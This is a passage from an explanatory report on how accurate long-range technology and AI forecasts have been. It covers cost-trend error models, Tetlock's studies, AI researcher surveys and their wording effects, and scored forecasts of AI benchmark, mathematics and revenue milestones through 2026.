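The success rate hardly changed with the horizon, the time between a forecast and its due date. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But a ten-year forecast counted as a success if it was wrong by up to three years, and a thirty-year forecast if it was wrong by up to nine, so similar success rates mean the errors in years grew with the horizon. Under this rule, Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of a human-level machine in 2029 would succeed if the machine arrived at any time from 2020 to 2038.

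Mullins also compared forecasting methods. The table leaves out two methods that had fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Judging the direction of a trend without figures | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16% |

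Forecasts that extended measured trends, as Moravec's and Kurzweil's did, succeeded more often than expert forecasts, but the comparison can't separate the quality of a method from the difficulty of the subjects in a few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single report, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1964. The score for measured trends depends heavily on one NASA report, *Outlook for Space*, which had 19 successes out of 28. Without it, the success rate for trends falls to 37%, about the same as for models.

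### Forecasting a cost

Cost trends are easier to study because researchers can use old price records to make thousands of forecasts whose outcomes they already know. Nagy and colleagues tested two rules this way in 2013. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The other is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

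*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of the two rules predicts too much progress, the other generally does too, and by a similar amount. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both therefore has little extra reason to believe it.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a product's cost as a trend with random shocks:

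log cost next year = log cost this year + trend + shock

The shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. To make a forecast, they take the average yearly change over the past m years and extend it for h years. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks accumulate. If one year's shock has variance K², the total after h years has variance h × K².
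- The estimated trend is itself slightly wrong, because it is an average of only m noisy changes. That average has variance K²/m. The forecast repeats the mistake every year for h years, which multiplies the variance by h².

Adding the two gives:

variance of the error = K² × (h + h²/m)

Suppose a forecaster has ten years of past prices, so m is 10. The bracket is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead and 30 + 900/10 = 120 for one thirty years ahead. The variance is 16 times as large at thirty years, and the typical error, which is its square root, is four times as large. A mistaken trend accounts for a third of the variance at five years and three quarters at thirty. More data would reduce that part, and with thirty years of past prices the bracket for the thirty-year forecast would fall from 120 to 60.

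The next table applies the formula, with m = 10, to four products in Farmer and Lafond's data. A typical error of "1.9 times" means about two thirds of actual costs should fall between the forecast divided by 1.9 and the forecast multiplied by 1.9. The last column converts the thirty-year error into time by dividing it by the yearly rate of improvement.

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Shock size (K) | Typical error, 5 years ahead | Typical error, 30 years ahead | The same error in years of progress |
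|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.9 times | 14 times | 5 |
| Memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | 2.8 times | 64 times | 9 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.5 times | 5 times | 16 |
| Polystyrene | 6% | 0.09 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 16 |

A thirty-year forecast of transistor prices could easily be wrong by a factor of 14, but transistors improve so quickly that this amounts to only about five years of progress. The forecast for polystyrene, a common plastic, has a much smaller price error, but that error amounts to many more years of progress.

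Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 products, from transistors to Japanese beer. From each past year, they forecast later prices using only the latest six years of prices, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Allowing for this makes the errors in the last column about 1.4 times as large, or roughly seven years for transistors.

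The thirty-year figures go beyond the horizons that Farmer and Lafond tested. Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 products that had shown no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. This exclusion favours the method, because a forecaster at the start of a new technology doesn't know whether it will clearly improve.

Even so, the method has an advantage over expert opinion, because it comes with an estimate of its likely error, and that estimate has passed a test. Experts have made large errors in both directions. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* describes a study in which more recent forecasts of energy technologies tended to be too pessimistic, with actual costs lower than predicted.

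Economists have obtained similar results for whole economies. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used historical data from many countries to make forecasts up to fifty years ahead, each with a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. For growth in income per person, inflation and growth in labour productivity, the ranges from several of their models contained the outcome close to 68% of the time in the typical country. It is therefore possible to estimate a forecast's uncertainty fairly accurately over several decades, at least for a quantity with a long record, though the range may be wide.

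### From a cost to the date of a new capability

These methods suit Moravec's forecast for the price of computing because he had decades of prices and a fixed target, 100 million MIPS for $1,000. On speed alone, most ways of counting put the result within several years of his date, which is about the error to expect from the transistor figures.

To forecast when a machine will gain a new ability, a forecaster also needs to know the threshold, which is the computing power that ability requires. Uncertainty about the threshold can easily be larger than uncertainty about the trend. Even if the cost of computing fell as fast as the cost of transistors in the table, it would take 18 years to get from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, and 60 years to cover the range of Cotra's estimates for training.

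Past prices can't show how much computing power a new ability will need. Every price series in Farmer and Lafond's data begins after the product already existed, so their tests don't cover predictions of when a product will first exist. Even with a perfect forecast of computer prices, Herbert Simon could not have worked out in 1957 when a computer would become chess champion. He would also have needed to know how many positions a second a champion program had to examine, and nobody knew that until programs came close to winning. If a new ability depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, there may be no threshold in computing power.

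When progress is fast, a mistake about the threshold shifts the forecast date less, as in Moravec's calculation. A tenfold mistake shifts it by less than five years at the rate for transistors, but by 23 years at the rate for solar panels. This may partly explain why Albright's panel and Kott and Perconti's graders both found forecasts about information technology more accurate. It is also a reason to take hardware-based forecasts of AI more seriously than similar forecasts about aircraft, for example. But fast hardware progress helps only if more computing power is what the task needs. Moravec's household robots were late even though the hardware for the first ones was ready on time.

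### Why the old forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser hoped that past forecasts would help Open Philanthropy judge how far to rely on its own. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasts. He found no study that graded a large and varied collection of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and avoided the main problems with such studies.

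Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be checked against the true figure, which was about 370. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to grade because it doesn't define "reliable". Another 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that only did well on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. Deep Blue had beaten people at chess by 2000, so on one reading the forecast came true.

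Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the right records. A 1980 forecast predicted how many cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, and the count also depends on where city boundaries are drawn.

Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so their success rates, like Kurzweil's, don't show whether they were overconfident. It is also hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were, because researchers seldom have a simple alternative to compare them with, such as an extension of the previous trend or a poll of educated people at the time. Mullins found that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser doesn't find her model of such a guess convincing.

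The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because many projects seem to have had no plan to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind the most prominent projects ever checked theirs. Few projects had several people or methods answer the same questions. When one group did better than another, the cause was usually unclear, because nobody had assigned the methods at random.

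Muehlhauser applied the same standards to Mullins's study, which his employer had paid for, and advised in his footnotes against drawing major conclusions from its results. One reason is that the study treats every forecast as a claim about the year something would first happen. For example, it treats a forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 as a forecast that the population would first reach that number in 2000, which is not quite what the forecasters meant.

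These gaps make the record weak evidence for or against a date such as 2030. A low success rate may result from a strict rule about timing, and a high one from easy questions. The ability to forecast technology decades ahead is largely untested, rather than shown to be poor.

### Skill at short and long horizons

The best evidence about forecasting skill comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose studies avoided most of these problems. He asked precise questions, required probabilities and scored the answers. Most of his questions were about politics and economics, and most had answers within five years.

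Philip Tetlock's first large project, reported in a 2005 book, asked specialists to forecast events one, three or five years ahead. They had trouble doing better than experts from other fields, or than simple rules based on how often such events had happened before. Popular accounts turned this into a claim that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which the study did not show.

Tetlock and his colleagues identified the superforecasters in a later project, the Good Judgment Project. Most of its questions closed within six months. The project's unpublished report, which Muehlhauser describes, measured how often forecasters put more than 50% on the right answer. According to the report, ordinary forecasters were close to chance about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance a year ahead, and about as well as they did four months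 before closing. This is good evidence of skill up to a year ahead. Their accuracy might keep declining slowly over longer periods, but the project had no questions that could test this.

Tetlock was once pessimistic about long-range forecasts. In 2015 he wrote that the accuracy of the experts in his first project had "declined toward chance five years out", and that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected from that description. The 2005 book could not show how accurate the experts were over longer horizons, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

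In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would have their borders changed.

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table gives averages over all three horizons.

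| Subject | Specialists | Others | Share of cases that changed within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly did better than other forecasters, and they beat a rule that always predicted the true average rate of change. Specialists on borders had no advantage. Errors grew on both subjects the further ahead the forecasts looked, but two and a half times as fast for borders. Specialist knowledge can therefore be useful in forecasting decades ahead, but how useful depends on the subject.

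Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about how much their results show. Only 47 people took part in the nuclear forecasts, 15 of them specialists, and they answered quickly. The only new nuclear powers were India, Pakistan and North Korea, so three countries largely decided the result. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly and have known warning signs, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". Forecasters could see in 1988 that Pakistan was working on a bomb, and they knew what it had taken other countries to build one. Nobody has built a human-level machine, so forecasters have no comparable record of the steps it takes.

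The same paper describes a common mistake that also affects timeline forecasts. People tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly chance adds up. If an event has a constant chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens within T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. Similarly, someone who thinks human-level AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year should give it about a 45% chance of arriving within thirty years, and their median forecast is 34 years away.

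Superforecasters became good at short-range questions partly by answering many of them and seeing the results. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 37 independent yes-or-no results to tell a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from someone tossing a coin. Someone who answers questions about the next six months can collect that many in a year, but someone who makes thirty-year forecasts at 35 sees the first results at 65, too late to learn much from them. Those results may also not be independent, because a single surprise, such as a war or a new way of building AI, can decide many long-range forecasts at once.

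The lack of results also makes disagreements hard to settle. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament did not materially change either side's views. Tetlock's 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war over the next hundred years, and the last of those forecasts runs until 2097.

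## What do surveys of AI researchers predict, and how much depends on the wording?

Surveys of AI researchers have generally put human-level machines later than 2030. In surveys from 2012 to 2023, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of such machines ranged from about 2040 to 2061. But the wording of the question can matter more than the year of the survey. In 2023, two questions that seem to describe almost the same event produced dates 69 years apart.

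### The main surveys

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, including people at AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited living AI researchers. About 170 people answered, or 31% of those contacted. They were asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

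Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, relied only on the group of 100, because most other surveys had reached mainly enthusiasts or people outside AI. Only 29 of the 100 replied. Their median dates were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years, so a few people gave very late dates. To check whether the people who hadn't replied held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of them to answer. Two did, and both gave earlier dates than the average, but two replies are too few to settle the question.

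AI Impacts has run larger surveys since 2016. It contacts everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, which were two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and six venues in 2023. Its definition is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts separately asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

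| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance: professions or tasks | 50% chance: all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 (most professions) | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 (every task) | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (every task) | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 (every task) | 2116 |

The dates for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed the definition (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), so their results don't fit in this series.

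The predicted date for machines being able to do every task barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely reason than the larger sample, because researchers from the four added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents. The subtitle of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". On policy, more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

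The 15% response rate may have biased the results, but AI Impacts took steps to limit this. It described the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, and it paid respondents $50. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a survey with over 20,000 invitations can expect a response rate of around 10%, and another large survey of AI researchers got 4%.

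AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer, and those who did expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. This doesn't correct for optimists being more likely to choose a career in AI.

### Every task or every occupation?

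Surveyed researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people long after they could do every task that well. The gap between the two dates was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Because jobs consist of tasks, the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put the two questions to different people, chosen at random, so individual researchers did not contradict themselves.

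Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. One difference they point out is that only the task question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This is unlikely to explain much of the gap. In one version of the survey, the median answer was a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of their doing every occupation within 50. For disruption alone to reduce 50% to 10%, researchers would have to think there was about an 80% chance of a disaster large enough to stop AI progress.

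The other difference is what respondents were asked beforehand. Before the question about all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last that machines could do. With that job in mind, they probably gave its date as the date for all occupations. People asked about "every task" without these earlier questions may have thought of typical tasks and forgotten the hardest ones. If so, the later date is the more literal answer, and 2047 is closer to a date for machines that can do most things.

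Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years estimated for every task. But the 19 years is for a typical area of AI, and machines can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level.

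Both questions also require more of machines than human-level intellectual work. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that "every task" includes physical ones and that the machines must be cheaper as well as better. Researchers might therefore have given an earlier date for intellectual work alone.

Summaries sometimes confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap but replaces AI Impacts' definition with Müller and Bostrom's easier one, which requires a machine to carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

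### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also divided its respondents at random in another way. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the event would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both. The median answers from 2023 were not consistent:

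| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Researchers asked to name the year by which machines would have a certain chance of doing every task gave a 50% chance within 20 years. Those asked to name the chance within a certain number of years gave 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. AI Impacts bases its published dates on combined curves, which reach 50% after 17 years (2040) for the first question and 34 years (2057) for the second. Its published date of 2047 combines the answers to both questions.

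For nearly every milestone in the surveys, researchers gave earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. One possible reason is that asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that such a year exists, so even a sceptic has to name one, while a sceptic asked for the chance within ten years can answer zero. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their dates would probably have been later if they had asked for probabilities.

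The answers to a single question also varied widely. When AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, about one in seven answered 4% or less, and about as many answered 75% or more.

### How averaging moves the date

Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a smooth curve that gives a probability for every year, then took the mean of all the curves. The published 50% date is the year in which this mean curve reaches 50%, not the group's median answer.

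In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested how much each step of the analysis affects the result. One step fitted a gamma distribution curve to each respondent's three answers. These curves have two adjustable numbers, so they can match two answers exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that fit all three answers. Some individual curves changed a lot, but the overall result barely moved.

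The choice of average matters much more. Suppose five researchers give chances of 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90% for a certain year. The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. In the real answers, a confident minority similarly raises the mean for early years, while a sceptical minority lowers it for distant years. Taking the mean of the years people named, instead of their probabilities, gives absurd results. The median wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years because a few people wrote enormous numbers.

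Adamczewski preferred to use the median and combine the answers about tasks and occupations. The table compares his result with his rerun of the original method. The rerun gives 2110 for occupations, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.

| Answers from 2023 | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
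| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first column is the most relevant to the 2030 projections. By the original method, researchers in 2023 gave about a 20% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2031. By Adamczewski's method, the chance doesn't reach 20% until 2048.

Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in combining the two questions, so the date of 2073 should not be read as a correction of 2047. Combining the questions also produces a date that neither group of respondents gave. His stronger argument is that reports should quote a range, such as 2048 to 2103, and show how far researchers disagree. He also found that people quote the task date far more often than the occupation date, which makes researchers seem to expect full automation sooner than their answers as a whole suggest. AI Impacts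 had acknowledged this bias in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which first reported that year's date as 2059.

### Milestones that have come due

AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. It counts a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories "could implement it in less than a year". In 2023, researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

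One of the exceptions was solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for this was about 2054, thirty years away, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). On November 20, 2026, less than two years after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the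 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge said he guided the approach until near the end, so a strict grader could call the proof a joint achievement. But he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a different Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September, and hundreds of other important open problems by October. A question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also counted AI that substantially assisted with a solution, so shared credit would not matter, and the median expert put the chance of either outcome by 2040 at 60%.

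Armstrong and colleagues used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The survey supports their point about timing, since researchers who knew the technology well were wrong by almost three decades.

Some other predictions were too early. The table adds dates from the 2016 survey, which Grace and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and one from 2023.

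| Milestone | Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2016 | About 2024 | Not reached by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | About 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
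| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Reached by 2026 |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2024 | About 2054 | Reached in 2026 |

A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition problems, on which the best student scored 90.

In these examples, researchers were too optimistic about work with physical objects and too pessimistic about writing, programming and mathematics. Moravec also predicted household robots too early. Between 2016 and 2023, the surveyed researchers similarly moved their dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later, and their date for AI researchers earlier. If this pattern holds, the surveys' dates for every task will be more misleading about intellectual work than about physical work.

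Six examples are too few to score the surveys. They are also a biased sample, because in 2026 people can score a prediction for 2054 only if the event came early, so the long-range predictions scored now will always make researchers look too pessimistic. Still, predicting thirty years for something that took two is a large error, and the Putnam prediction was a similar error in the same field.

Another figure exaggerates the opposite error, predicting dates that were too early. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, but AI Impacts kept asking about tasks that AI had arguably already done. The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019, yet in 2023 AI Impacts still asked when AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker. Respondents could give only future dates, so any task with a 2016 date before 2023 was bound to move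 later.

### Are AI researchers good forecasters of AI?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the economic and political factors that affect progress. The wording effects are the best evidence for this concern. Asking about jobs moved the predicted date by decades, which suggests that many researchers had not worked out when they expected machines to match people before they took the survey.

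Luke Muehlhauser suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter wait seems too soon without a clear path to the technology and a longer one seems overconfident. In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted waits until machines could do every task were 45, 37 and 24 years, all within that range. Muehlhauser also had the impression, from a chart of older predictions, that the expected date had been getting about a year later every year. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date instead barely changed for six years and then became much earlier, which suggests that researchers do respond to what happens in their field.

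The argument for surveying AI researchers is that they know how the technology works and how quickly it has improved. There is some evidence that this helps, as Todd found that AI experts underestimated recent progress, but by less than superforecasters and the general public did. AI Impacts argues more modestly in its *FAQ* that every policy on AI depends on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. It adds that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

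AI researchers' knowledge would be more useful if they explained how they reached their dates. Muehlhauser found that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for others to locate the source of a disagreement. When he changed people's minds about one part of their reasoning, such as how to allow for the field's early lack of funding, they rarely changed their overall date. Their dates may therefore not have come from the reasons they gave.

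He also noted that the surveys of his time roughly agreed with extrapolations from computer hardware, but warned against treating this as independent confirmation. Moravec's and Kurzweil's projections had been well known for years, and many of the researchers may have had them in mind when they answered the surveys.

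## How have forecasts of AI progress made since 2022 turned out?

Most forecasts of AI progress from the past four years that have come due predicted slower progress than occurred, especially in mathematics, programming and the revenue of AI companies. The main exceptions are a scenario called AI 2027, where actual progress has been roughly three quarters as fast as predicted, and several dates that the heads of AI companies gave. These forecasts are easier to grade than the pioneers' or Kurzweil's because many came with probabilities and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true.

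### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the superforecasters' estimates for Cotra's model, ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, they stopped revising their answers on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, the institute reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

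The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about AI. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
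| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A good forecaster will sometimes give 2.3% to an event that then happens, but bad luck is a less convincing explanation for four surprises in the same direction. The four aren't independent, since faster progress in language models could explain them all. However closely they are linked, though, the chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. The superforecasters' figures therefore imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four outcomes, and the experts' figures at most 8.6%.

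Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

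The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions. A rule that assumed no change would have failed badly on the four AI questions, so the overall result doesn't support using that rule for them.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. The participants were therefore not too cautious about technology in general. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate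 for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

The organisers had hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-run questions to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. They found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. This question is still open. It depends on one philosopher's judgement, but it will have a definite answer. The superforecasters' errors on the AI tests are only weak evidence that 1% is too low, because a program can win a mathematics medal and still be unable to do most other intellectual work.

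### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict how AI would perform by the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their predictions with the results. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

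Five of the questions were about benchmarks, standard sets of problems for measuring what AI systems can do. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
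| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it wrote this when the best known score was 66.3%. A later correction doubled the forecast's error. The Cybench median was 20 points too low. Some forecasters thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate from the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

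Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is the current rate of income projected over a full year.) The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. This explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

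But the forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Most questions run to 2030 or later, so few have final answers yet. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with the results so far.

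| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
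| Length of software task AI can complete, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The last row uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which the system succeeds 80% of the time.

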